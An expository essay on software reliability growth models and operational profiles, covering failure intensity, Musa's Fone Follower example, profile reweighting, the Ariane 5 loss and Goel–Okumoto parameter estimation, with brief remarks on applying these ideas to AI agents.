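# Software reliability growth models and operational profiles, and whether they apply to AI agents

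## Faults, failures and what software reliability measures

Software reliability is the probability that a program will run without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Lyu's *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Software Reliability Engineering* uses this standard definition as the basis of the subject. Engineers have tried to estimate this probability since the early 1970s, largely with software reliability growth models and operational profiles. A growth model is a statistical model that predicts future failures from the times of past ones while programmers are still fixing the program. An operational profile, which John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described, lists what users ask of a program and how often, and so ties test results to real use.

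Both ideas were developed for conventional programs, which give the same output for the same input in the same state. AI agents carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. They may act differently on identical inputs, and their behaviour changes whenever a developer replaces the underlying model. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that the old concepts of reliability still hold for language models, although the modelling becomes much harder. Judging that argument requires an understanding of the older terms.

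### Failures and faults

A failure is an event in which the system does not deliver the required service, such as a wrong total on an invoice or a crash. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) also counts a correct answer as a failure if it arrives later than the requirements allow. A fault is a defect in the software that causes a failure when certain inputs or states activate it. It can remain in the code for years with no visible effect.

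A system can meet its written specification and still not do what is required, because the specification itself can be wrong. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, therefore counts it as a service failure either when the system departs from its specification or when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

Testing also requires an oracle, a procedure for deciding whether an outcome was a failure. The oracle may be a human reviewer or an automatic check. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers to the European Space Agency, Littlewood and Strigini (1997) warn that oracles pass some failures and reject some good results. These errors carry over into the reliability estimate. If a program fails once in 1,000 tasks and the oracle wrongly rejects one good result in 100, the tester will count about eleven failures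 per 1,000 tasks, ten of them spurious. Zhao gives the tone of an email as a hard case for any oracle, because the right verdict depends partly on what the user wanted.

Faults are harder to count than failures. When a program fails, a programmer changes it until it works, and "the fault" is whatever the change altered. But as Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) point out in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, many other changes would have fixed the same failure, and a second team debugging the same program might end up with a different list of faults. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a tester who needs a series of fixes to clear up a problem and so appears to have found more faults than a better tester who clears it up with one.

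Both groups prefer to speak of a failure region, the set of inputs on which the program fails until a particular fix is made. The size of a fault is the probability that a random input from actual use falls inside its region. An estimate of how many faults remain in a program therefore rests on a less precisely defined concept than an estimate of how often the program will fail.

### Why a program that never wears out fails at random

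Software does not wear out or fatigue as hardware does. Butler and Finelli observe in their NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that software faults are present from the start, so in one sense a program is either correct or incorrect. If a conventional program fails on a certain input, it will fail on that input every time until somebody fixes it. Engineers have long called such failures "systematic", in contrast to the "random" failures of hardware, and the label seems to rule out describing them with probabilities.

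Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers the contrast between systematic and random failures very misleading. "Systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure. The user still sees failures at unpredictable times, because nobody knows when the next input that activates a fault will arrive.

Suppose a payroll program miscalculates the pay of anyone who changes both job grade and tax district in the same month. The program is deterministic, but the office that runs it may see seven correct months, one error in the eighth and two in the ninth, depending on when staff make both changes. Littlewood and Strigini identify two separate uncertainties. An observer does not know which of the possible inputs cause failures, or which inputs will arrive next. Someone who had found every fault in the payroll code would still not know when staff will next make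 both changes.

Some failures look random in a stronger sense, because they disappear when a programmer tries to reproduce them. The cause may be a condition that nobody recorded, such as the load from other programs on the same computer. Littlewood and Strigini handle these cases by defining the input to include everything that affects the outcome, including leftover memory contents and the state of the machine. Under this definition, the same input always produces the same output, and the only uncertainty is which input comes next.

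Reliability is therefore a property of a program in a particular use. An office whose staff never change tax district will never trigger the payroll fault. Littlewood notes that the reliability of one operating system can differ greatly from site to site, so the definition has to include the conditions of use.

### Failure intensity and exposure

The simplest mathematical description starts from a small, constant probability *p* that any one input causes a failure. If inputs are independent and *K* of them arrive every hour, the program receives *Kt* inputs in *t* hours and survives them all with probability (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*). Butler and Finelli show that when *p* is small and the number of inputs is large, this is very nearly exp(−*Kpt*). Writing λ for *Kp* gives the standard formula:

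R(t) = exp(−λt)

Here R(t) is the reliability, the probability of no failure up to time *t*, and λ is the failure intensity, the expected number of failures per unit of exposure at a given moment. Exposure is the amount of use, in this case measured in hours.

A program that fails on one input in 10,000 and receives 20 inputs an hour has a failure intensity of 0.002 per hour, or one failure every 500 hours on average. Its reliability over a 40-hour week is exp(−0.08), about 0.92, so roughly one week in thirteen contains a failure. Its reliability over 500 hours is exp(−1), about 0.37, so it is more likely than not to fail before its mean time between failures has passed.

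Failures that arrive in this way form a Poisson process. The chance of a failure in any very short interval is λ times the length of the interval, whatever happened earlier, and the probability of exactly *k* failures in time *t* is (λt)^k exp(−λt)/k!. Musa and Ackerman compare software failures with calls reaching a telephone switchboard and taxis breaking down in a city, which statisticians also model as Poisson processes.

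The mean value function, m(t), is the expected cumulative number of failures by time *t*, and its slope is the failure intensity. For unchanging software in steady use, such as Musa and Ackerman's example of a program permanently installed in a computer terminal, the failure intensity is a constant λ, so m(t) = λt, a straight line. If programmers remove faults as failures reveal them, the curve should flatten, and each growth model proposes a shape for that curve.

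λ is constant only if the software and its pattern of use stay the same and failures don't cluster. Failures often do cluster. Control software, for example, reads its sensors many times a second, and each reading resembles the last, so one failure tends to be followed by others. Zhao warns that because of this dependence, 2,000 observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials.

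Calendar time is usually a poor unit of exposure, since a program that is not running cannot fail. Musa and Ackerman prefer execution time, the processor time that the program uses. Where they cannot measure it directly, they count commands and multiply by the average time per command. Littlewood and Strigini advise looking for the unit in which the failure intensity is roughly constant. The unit might be miles for a vehicle, and tasks or tool calls for an agent.

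### Failure on demand

The natural reliability measure for a system that works only when called on is the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is one complete request or task put to the system. Hours are the wrong unit for a reactor's emergency protection system, for example, because it may wait for months and then have to act at once. Littlewood gives two contrasting requirements: one failure in 1,000 demands for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, and a failure probability of one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft flight control. Comparing the two figures requires knowing how often the reactor calls on its protection system.

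The probability of failure on demand is the sum of the probabilities, in use, of all the demands on which the program fails. Suppose a booking program fails on every group of ten or more passengers and on nothing else. If two requests in 1,000 are for such groups, the probability of failure on demand is 0.002, and the program has about an 82% chance of handling 100 requests without failure. If a travel agent uses the same program and one request in 20 is for a large group, the probability is 0.05, and the chance of handling 100 requests without failure falls below 1%.

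Testers cannot usually list every demand, so they run a random sample and use the proportion that fail as the estimate, with a confidence interval for the sampling error. They must also decide where a demand begins and ends. This is easy for a reactor trip but harder for Zhao's example of a service that must "resolve one billing dispute" over several turns of conversation. The assessor has to decide in advance how to score a dispute if the customer gives up or the case passes to a human.

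### Adams's study of IBM software

Faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures, and the classic evidence comes from Ed Adams's 1984 study. According to Cobb and Mills's *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (1990), Adams examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used software products over several years and traced each one to its origin. He sorted the faults into eight classes by how often each would cause a failure in use. Cobb and Mills averaged the results for the nine products and calculated how much each class contributes to the failures a typical user meets.

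| Mean time between failures from one such fault (years of use) | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

About a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. These faults could be observed only because IBM had many customers, since 5,000 installations running for a year would meet any given one about once. This rarest class held between 31% and 34% of the faults in each of the nine products. The two most active classes held 1.4% of the faults but produced 53.7% of the failures.

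Zhao illustrates the consequence for repair work with arithmetic. Failure intensities add, so 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years together cause 100 × 1/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year. One fault that causes a failure every five years contributes 0.2, so fixing it helps as much as fixing 1,000 of the rare ones. A program whose only defects are the hundred rare faults has a 98% chance of running for a year without failure, compared with 82% for a program whose only defect is the frequent fault.

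This arithmetic treats all failures as equally bad. A fault that destroys a customer's records once in 5,000 years of use may deserve attention before one that misaligns a heading every five years, and across 10,000 installations the first fault will destroy records about twice a year. The usual remedy is to define severity classes and estimate a separate failure intensity for each.

### Debug testing and operational testing

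Because the number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often it fails, testing has two purposes that need different methods. Frankl and colleagues named these methods debug testing and operational testing. In debug testing, the tester chooses demands likely to provoke failures, such as extreme values or rarely used paths through the code, to find faults and remove them. In operational testing, the tester draws demands at random with the frequencies of real use to estimate reliability. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, in which an instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, and operational testing to a driving test, in which an examiner assesses how the candidate drives.

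The failure rate in tests designed to expose faults is not an estimate of how often a program will fail in use. If a tester writes 1,000 deliberately awkward cases and the program fails on 30, the 3% failure rate reflects the tester's choice of cases. Users might meet a failure in one request in ten or one in a million.

The claim that operational testing is also the better way to improve a program is more contested. Operational testing finds faults with probability proportional to their size, so it tends to reach the damaging ones first. Cobb and Mills used Adams's data to compare it with coverage testing, a form of debug testing that tries to exercise every path through a program, and put operational testing's advantage at 21 to one. Their calculation gives the average size of the fault that operational testing finds first, but they did not divide this by the corresponding average for coverage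 testing. Doing so with the same table gives a ratio of about 30.

Both figures apply only to the first fix and assume that coverage testing is as likely to find a tiny fault as a huge one. Frankl and colleagues dropped that assumption and modelled testers whose guesses about where the faults are may be good or bad. They found that each method delivers the more reliable program in some cases. But they concluded that debug testing, unlike operational testing, gives the developer no defensible estimate of the reliability achieved.

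Zhao places many of the benchmarks that rank language models closer to debug testing, because their designers collect difficult tasks that expose weaknesses. A high score on such a benchmark can be good evidence of capability without showing how often a given user will encounter a failure. Testers can still estimate reliability from deliberately hard cases if they know how much more often each kind of case appears in the test than in use, and reweight the results to match.

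## The operational profile and what happens when it is wrong

To reweight test results, a tester needs to know how often each kind of demand arises in use. The operational profile gives the probability of each kind of demand, and these probabilities add up to one. Musa (1996) recalled in *The Operational Profile* that he and two co-authors developed the idea in a 1987 book to make testing as realistic as possible.

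Most programs can receive far more distinct demands than anyone could list, so Musa grouped them into operations. An operation is a major task that returns control to the system when it finishes, such as forwarding one fax. If operation *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of all use and fails with probability *θᵢ*, the probability that a randomly chosen demand fails is

θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₙθₙ

Testers estimate each *θᵢ* by running the program, and they learn each *pᵢ* by studying its users. But *θᵢ* also depends on the users, because it is an average over all the inputs an operation can receive, weighted by how often each occurs. If fax forwarding works for local numbers and fails for foreign ones, its failure probability depends on how often subscribers forward faxes abroad.

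### From customers to operations

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a systematic way to find the probabilities. The developer starts with the organisations that buy the system and works down to the software in five steps:

1. The customer profile lists the types of buyer and each type's share of use.
2. The user profile lists the types of people who work with the system, such as clerks and administrators.
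3. The system-mode profile covers conditions under which the pattern of use differs, such as normal load and overload.
4. The functional profile lists the tasks that users want done in each mode, described as the users see them.
5. The operational profile translates those tasks into the operations that the finished software carries out.

Suppose a manufacturer sells an office telephone switch to hotels, which account for 60% of use, and to hospitals, which account for 40%. Switchboard staff generate 30% of the use in hotels and 50% in hospitals, so their share of all use is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.38. If three-quarters of their work happens under normal load, and 40% of that work is transferring calls, these transfers make up 0.38 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.114 of all use. If the software uses different code for transfers inside the building and transfers to outside lines, the developer lists them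 as two operations. If two-thirds of these transfers stay inside, the operations have probabilities of 0.076 and 0.038.

Working downwards helps because somebody can usually answer the question at each step. A sales department knows how many hospitals it supplies, though it is unlikely to know how often the software transfers a call to an outside line.

Musa's later course material has a shorter procedure. In the version in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Williams and Musa, 2014), the developer identifies who or what starts operations, lists the operations, has experts review the list, finds how often each operation occurs, and divides each rate by the total. As a rough guide, an operation belongs on the list if it differs from every other by more than 100 lines of code, because its tests are then likely to reveal different faults. A typical list has between 20 and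 several hundred operations, and each operation takes about half an hour of staff time.

The rates can come from system logs, records of an earlier release, or the business case for the product. If there is no data, Williams and Musa suggest the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates and revise them after seeing one another's.

### Fone Follower

Musa's standard teaching example is Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service that he adapted from an AT&T project, changing the name and some details. Subscribers phone in and enter the numbers where they expect to be at different times. The service forwards their voice calls and faxes to those numbers. Unanswered voice calls go to the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then to voice mail.

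A slide from Musa's course, *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), lists the subscriber, the telephone network and the system itself as initiators of operations. Williams and Musa add a system administrator. The probabilities below come from Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*. The last column shows how 500 test cases would divide in strict proportion to use.

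| Operation | Probability | Share of 500 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 | 90 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 | 85 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 | 85 |
| Fax call | 0.15 | 75 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after page | 0.12 | 60 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after page | 0.10 | 50 |
| Subscriber enters phone numbers | 0.10 | 50 |
| Audit a section of the number database | 0.009 | 4.5 |
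| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0.0005 |

If the service handled 100,000 operations an hour, about 15,000 would be faxes, and it would recover from a hardware failure about once every ten hours. If test cases were allocated strictly in proportion to use, the three rarest operations would get none. Williams and Musa therefore advise running every operation at least once, unless it is both very rare and non-critical.

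Testers use the profile again in the load test, after they have run each new case on its own. In a load test, many cases run at once under realistic conditions, and a test program starts operations at random times with the probabilities in the profile. Load testing is the stage most like operational testing.

Tests resemble field use only down to the level of the operation. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article by Musa, testers choose among the classes of input within an operation with equal probability. One class of fax call is a call forwarded to a local number. If there were four classes of fax call and nine faxes in ten went to local numbers, only a quarter of the fax tests would use a local number. The estimate of *θᵢ* would then be wrong even if every *pᵢ* were right.

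### The gains that Musa reported

Musa argued in 1993 that if a company tests operations in proportion to their use and has to stop early and ship the product, the most-used operations will have had the most testing, and reliability will be the highest practically achievable for the time spent.

Williams and Musa illustrate this with a program that has two operations, A with 90% of use and B with 10%. Each contains ten faults, and the team has ten hours, enough to find and fix ten faults in total. If the team divides its time equally, five faults remain in each operation, or 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 faults weighted by use. If it spends nine hours on A and one on B, one fault remains in A and nine in B, or 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 weighted by use.

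Proportional testing is a sensible rule of thumb, but it is not the best plan even in this example. Spending all ten hours on A would leave ten faults in B and none in A, for a weighted figure of 1.0. In practice, later faults in an operation take longer to find than early ones, which favours spreading the effort.

Musa's main example of the benefits is Definity, a telephone switch that AT&T sold to businesses. According to the StickyMinds article, AT&T applied Musa's wider method, called software reliability engineering, to two releases. Customer-reported problems fell by a factor of ten, system testing took half as long, and total development time fell by 30%. Thousands of the switches ran for two years without a serious service outage. According to Musa, the method takes no more than three staff days per person to start and 0.1% to 3% of the project budget to run.

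We cannot attribute all of these gains to the profile, because the figures measure the combined effect of several quality initiatives on Definity over five years. *A software reliability engineering success story* (Jensen, 1995) describes these initiatives, which included incremental development, in which a team builds and tests a product in stages.

AT&T's approval of software reliability engineering as a "best current practice" in May 1991 provides broader evidence. Musa reports in *Software reliability-engineered testing* that approval typically required use on eight to ten projects with large, documented benefit-to-cost ratios, and that AT&T approved only five of the 30 practices proposed that year. However, a requirement for successful projects doesn't show how many others tried the method and gained little.

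### A profile that is wrong

Suppose the testers of a customer database expect 70% of operations to be searches, 25% edits and 5% file imports, and they test in those proportions. In the field, customers import files far more often.

| Operation | Probability of failure | Share in testing | Contribution in testing | Share in field | Contribution in field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.001 | 70% | 0.0007 | 40% | 0.0004 |
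| Edit | 0.004 | 25% | 0.0010 | 30% | 0.0012 |
| Import | 0.05 | 5% | 0.0025 | 30% | 0.0150 |
| Total | | 100% | 0.0042 | 100% | 0.0166 |

The program fails about four times as often in the field as in testing, although its code is unchanged. The chance of getting through 100 demands without a failure drops from 66% to 19%. Imports cause 60% of the failures in testing and 90% in the field.

In *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), Bell Labs engineers used data from testing a large industrial system to predict its quality in the field. The reliability they expected differed from what they measured in the beta test, a trial with customers before general release. They attributed the gap to differences in operational profile.

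### Correcting for a known mismatch

If the testers recorded which operation each test belonged to, and later learn the field profile, they can correct the estimate without running more tests. They weight each result by the operation's share of field use divided by its share of testing. In the database example, the weights are 0.40/0.70 ≈ 0.57 for searches, 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 for edits and 0.30/0.05 = 6 for imports.

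In 10,000 tests under the original profile, the testers would expect 7 search failures, 10 edit failures and 25 import failures. The raw estimate is 42/10,000 = 0.0042. The weighted counts are 7 × 0.57 ≈ 4, 10 × 1.2 = 12 and 25 × 6 = 150. They add up to 166, so the correct estimate is 166/10,000 = 0.0166.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result depends mostly on only 500 import tests. The standard error of the reweighted estimate is about 0.0030, compared with 0.0013 for 10,000 tests drawn from the field profile. The 10,000 mismatched tests therefore give only as much precision as about 1,900 well-matched ones.

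However, a deliberate mismatch can reduce the standard error. If the testers had known that imports were common and fragile, they could have used 13% of the tests for searches, 20% for edits and 67% for imports. After reweighting, the standard error would be about 0.0010, lower than if they had tested in proportion to use.

Reweighting works only if each operation fails as often in the field as it did in testing. If customers import larger files than the testers did, the figure of 0.05 is wrong, and changing the weights won't fix it. Reweighting also fails for any operation the testers never ran, because calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero. If untested operations make up 2% of field use, a tester can say only that these operations add between 0 and 0.02 to the failure probability.

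### Rescaling when the faults are unknown

The database example assumes that testers know how often each operation fails. After a successful test campaign, they usually know only that they have fixed every fault they found. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, worked out how a change of profile can affect reliability in that situation.

Bishop starts with a single fault that causes a failure with probability λ on each test. The chance that it survives *T* tests and then causes a failure on the next one is λ(1 − λ)^T. This is small if λ is large, because testing will almost certainly have exposed the fault, and also if λ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure. It is largest at λ = 1/(T + 1), where it is still less than 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. A program that started with *N* faults therefore has a failure probability below N/(eT) on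 the next test. For 12 faults and 10,000 tests, the limit is about 0.00044.

This limit holds while the profile stays the same. For a new profile, Bishop divides how often each stretch of code runs in operation by how often it ran in testing, then averages these ratios over the program, weighted by the length of each stretch. A stretch of code that ran in 1% of tests and runs in 50% of real demands has a ratio of 50. In a small example with three equal stretches, one such change raises the limit by a factor of 17.

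Bishop tried the method on a program with 12 known faults that decides whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. In one set of 10,000 tests, every input value was equally likely. In another, central values were the most common, and in a third, extreme values were. For a program tested with equally likely values, a change of profile hardly affected the limit, multiplying it by 1.2 for a move to extreme values and by 0.9 for a move to central ones. For a program tested mainly on central values and then used on extreme ones, the factor was 346, which would raise the limit from 0.00044 to about 0.15, because the code that checks for out-of-range values had hardly run in testing.

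A second program, which the European Space Agency used to analyse antennas, had 28 known faults. It was much less sensitive, with factors of 1.1 and 3.8 for the two directions of change. In both programs, the failure probabilities that Bishop calculated from the known faults stayed within the rescaled limits.

Bishop's method assumes that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault and that a faulty section fails in proportion to how often it runs. He calls these assumptions debatable and tested them on only two programs. Still, broad testing protects against a wrong profile much better than narrow testing does.

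### Studies of sensitivity to profile errors

In *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*, Musa (1994) studied how much a wrong profile distorts a growth model's predictions. Two research groups that tested this experimentally reached different answers.

In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego simulated programs using randomly generated flow graphs, which map the paths a program can take, and introduced errors into the operational profile. They then estimated reliability with two standard growth models, Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto, and with a version of each that also accounted for test coverage. The error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile, and they concluded that the field needed more robust models.

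Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs. testing accuracy*, studied one software system whose faults they knew in advance, so they could measure its true reliability during testing and compare it with the predictions of several growth models. They repeated the comparison for different profiles. Errors in the profile did not heavily affect the accuracy of the predictions, but the size of the effect depended on how accurately the system had been tested.

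A simple calculation suggests how both results could be right. For a fixed program, an error in the profile changes the failure probability in direct proportion. While testers are removing faults, the profile also affects which faults they find. Suppose an operation contains a fault that makes it fail one time in 20. After 1,000 tests, the fault has an 8% chance of remaining if the operation gets 5% of the tests, and a 61% chance if it gets only 1%. A fivefold error in the profile therefore makes the fault about seven times as likely to remain. After 10,000 tests, the chance is below 1% in both cases, so the error in the profile hardly matters.

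On this account, Chen and colleagues would see large, uneven effects in lightly tested programs, and Pasquini and colleagues would see small ones in a thoroughly tested system. This is only a plausible reconciliation, because simulated programs and a real system differ in many other ways. The reassuring result also comes from only one real system, which is limited evidence given how differently Bishop's two programs behaved.

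### Ariane 5

The loss of Ariane 5 Flight 501 is an expensive example of testing software for the wrong conditions. The European rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traces the loss to software that engineers had carried over almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4.

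The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. One of its routines aligned the instruments before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. It still ran for about 40 seconds of flight, because on Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart of the countdown after a late hold. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

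The routine calculated a value that depended on horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, whose maximum is 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed within the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the value overflowed. The designers had protected four of the seven variables at risk of overflow, but not this one, because they believed it had a large margin of safety.

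The backup unit, which ran identical software, shut down first, and the active unit followed a fraction of a second later. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions. The rocket turned sharply and broke apart.

Ariane 4's successful flights showed in real operation that the software was reliable on that rocket's trajectory, but they contained no information about the velocities that Ariane 5 would reach. A condition with probability zero in Ariane 4's operational profile had a probability close to one in Ariane 5's, and the software failed whenever it occurred. Reweighting the Ariane 4 results cannot correct for this, because none of them cover that condition.

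The project's engineers had the right profile because they knew the planned trajectory, but the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory data out of the specification for the inertial reference system, so nobody tested the system against it. According to the Lions report, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the failure. In 1992 the project had also decided to replace the real units with software models in simulations of the complete flight, partly because it regarded the units as already qualified. *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA's summary of the findings, describes the tests as "not sufficiently representative".

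The wrong operational profile was only part of the failure. The Lions board also criticised the decision to shut down a working computer after a software error, and argued that engineers should assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. A stress test at extreme velocities, chosen without regard to how often they occur, would also have found the fault.

### Objections and replies

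In the StickyMinds article, Musa argues that the data for an operational profile usually exists, although many developers doubt that they can know the probabilities in advance. He says the data is often in the business departments, where engineers seldom look. A company normally estimates how much customers will use each function before it approves a new product. Musa also argues that a profile with errors is far better than none.

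That reply is convincing for deciding what to test, but less convincing for estimating reliability. The database testers badly misjudged the share of imports, but they still ran 500 import tests and would have discovered that importing was the weak point. Their reliability figure, however, was wrong by a factor of four.

A tester who distrusts the profile can report a range. However customers use the database, its failure probability must lie between 0.001 and 0.05, the probabilities for its most and least reliable operations. Improving imports until they fail no more often than edits would narrow the range to between 0.001 and 0.004. *Sensitivity of Software System Reliability to Usage Profile Changes* (Weyns and Runeson, 2007) gives a more refined calculation, using a Markov model to convert uncertainty about the profile into uncertainty about the predicted reliability. The model represents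 use as a series of steps, with a probability for each transition between them.

Customers also differ from one another, and their habits change. To account for the differences among AT&T's customers, Juhlin (1992), in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, split the profile into a configuration profile, which describes how customers set the system up, and a usage profile, which describes what they do with it. Combining the two gave a manageable set of test environments, each similar to the environments of some actual customers.

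To track changes in use over time, Williams and Musa recommend building a counter into the software to record which operations users run. The provider of an AI service could take similar counts from its logs or from a field trial. Bishop recommends comparing such records with the test profile and adjusting the reliability limit when they differ. He also advises extra tests of the least-used code, because a change of profile does the most damage there.

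Without such records, a change in use is easy to mistake for a change in the software. Bishop shows data for a commercial telephone switch that suddenly became less reliable after about a tenth of a year of use, and suggests the cause may have been the move from field trials to full service. Musa warned testers that a rise in failure intensity during system testing often means they have changed how they select tests.

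The most serious objection concerns rare but critical operations. In Fone Follower, recovery from a hardware failure occurs once in a million operations, so testers who followed the profile strictly would need about a million tests to see it once. The overall reliability figure would not reveal a problem either. Williams and Musa set a target of 100 failures per million calls for Fone Follower's own software. If recovery failed every time, it would add about one failure per million calls, and the product could still meet its target while a hardware fault left subscribers without service.

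Musa dealt with this by adjusting the profile for criticality. Testers run more tests on critical operations than their frequency justifies, and they can reweight the results afterwards to estimate overall reliability. But a critical operation also needs its own reliability requirement, because reweighting returns it to its tiny share of the total, where its failures barely change the overall estimate. If testers simulated 5,000 hardware failures and the service recovered from all of them, they could say with 95% confidence that recovery fails less than about once in 1,700 attempts. A company can compare that figure with what it would lose if recovery failed.

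## How the Goel–Okumoto model estimates remaining faults

Reweighting and rescaling correct for a change in how people use a program. During development the program also changes, because programmers repair it after failures. A failure rate averaged over the whole test includes failures from earlier versions, most of them worse than the current one. Growth models instead fit a curve to the failure times, and in many of these models the curve levels off at the total number of faults.

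Goel and Okumoto introduced the best-known curve in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures* (1979). *A Comprehensive Analysis of Proportional Intensity-based Software Reliability Models with Covariates*, by Li, Dohi and Okamura, reports that researchers have proposed more than 200 growth models, many of them variations on this one. *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations* (2026) notes that such models remain in wide use.

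### The Jelinski–Moranda model

Goel and Okumoto built on a model that Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, records that Shooman arrived at the same idea independently in that year. The program starts with *N* faults. Each one causes failures at the same rate φ per hour, independently of the others. As soon as a fault causes a failure, the programmers remove it without adding a new one. Before the *i*th failure, *i* − 1 faults have gone, so the failure intensity is

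λ = φ(N − i + 1)

Suppose a program has 22 faults and φ is 0.02 per hour. The failure intensity starts at 0.44 per hour, and the average wait for the first failure is 2.3 hours. After ten repairs, the intensity is 0.24 per hour and the average wait for the next failure is 4.2 hours. When one fault remains, the average wait is 50 hours.

The model estimates *N* from how quickly the gaps between failures grow. Ten repairs cut the failure intensity by 45% if the program started with 22 faults, but by only 1% if it started with 1,000. So the faster the gaps grow, the fewer faults are left.

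### Deriving the Goel–Okumoto curve

In the Jelinski–Moranda model the failure intensity falls in steps, at moments that nobody can predict. Goel and Okumoto replaced the steps with a smooth average. Let *a* be the expected total number of faults and m(t) the expected number of failures by time *t*. If each failure removes one fault, an average of *a* − m(t) faults remain. If each remaining fault causes failures at rate *b*, then

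dm/dt = b(a − m(t))

The number of remaining faults therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample. Since m(0) = 0, the number remaining at time *t* is a·exp(−bt), which gives the mean value function and its slope, the failure intensity:

m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt))

λ(t) = ab·exp(−bt)

The number of failures in any period follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the rise in m(t) over that period, and the numbers in separate periods are independent. Statisticians call this a non-homogeneous Poisson process, because the failure intensity varies with time. The probability of no failure in the next *x* hours, after *T* hours of testing, is

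R(x | T) = exp(−[m(T + x) − m(T)])

Li and colleagues describe another way to derive the same curve. Suppose the number of faults in a new program follows a Poisson distribution with mean *a*, and testers find each fault after an independent random time. If F(t) is the probability that they have found a given fault by time *t*, then m(t) = a·F(t). An exponential distribution for the finding time gives the Goel–Okumoto model, and other distributions give other growth models. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the same exponential form as a limiting case of a step-by-step model of language-model agents.

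The parameter *a* is the number of failures that testers would expect to see if they tested and repaired the program forever. Because it is an average, it need not be a whole number. The parameter *b* is the rate at which each remaining fault causes failures. A fault takes 1/*b* hours on average to cause a failure, and the expected number of remaining faults halves every 0.69/*b* hours. Like any failure rate, *b* depends on the operational profile as well as on the code.

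### Estimating the two parameters

Testers usually estimate *a* and *b* by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed failure times most probable. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, give the calculation for a test that ends at its last failure. For a test that ends at a fixed time *T*, after *n* failures at times t₁ to tₙ, the logarithm of the likelihood is

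ln L = Σ ln λ(tᵢ) − m(T)

The sum is large if the failure intensity is high at the times when failures occurred. The term −m(T) is a penalty for predicting failures that did not occur. For the Goel–Okumoto model this becomes

ln L = n ln a + n ln b − b Σtᵢ − a(1 − exp(−bT))

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each parameter is zero. For *a*, this gives

a = n / (1 − exp(−bT))

This is the same as requiring m(T) = *n*, so the fitted curve always passes through the observed total. For *b*, after substituting for *a* and dividing by *n*, the condition is

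mean failure time = 1/b − T/(exp(bT) − 1)

The right-hand side is the model's expected time of a failure, given that it occurs before *T*. No formula gives *b* directly, so testers find it by trial or with a numerical routine. The estimates depend only on the number of failures, the length of the test, and the mean time from the start of the test to each failure.

### A worked example

If a team tests a program for 100 hours and sees 20 failures, at an average of 30 hours after the start, the right-hand side must equal 30 hours. It is 50 − 15.7 = 34.3 hours with *b* = 0.02 and 33.3 − 5.2 = 28.1 hours with *b* = 0.03, so the estimate lies between these values, at *b* ≈ 0.0267.

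The expected total is then *a* = 20/(1 − exp(−2.67)) ≈ 21.5, so about 1.5 faults remain. Each causes failures at a rate of 0.0267 per hour, so the failure intensity at the end of the test is about 0.04 per hour, or one failure every 25 hours. At the start it was 0.57 per hour.

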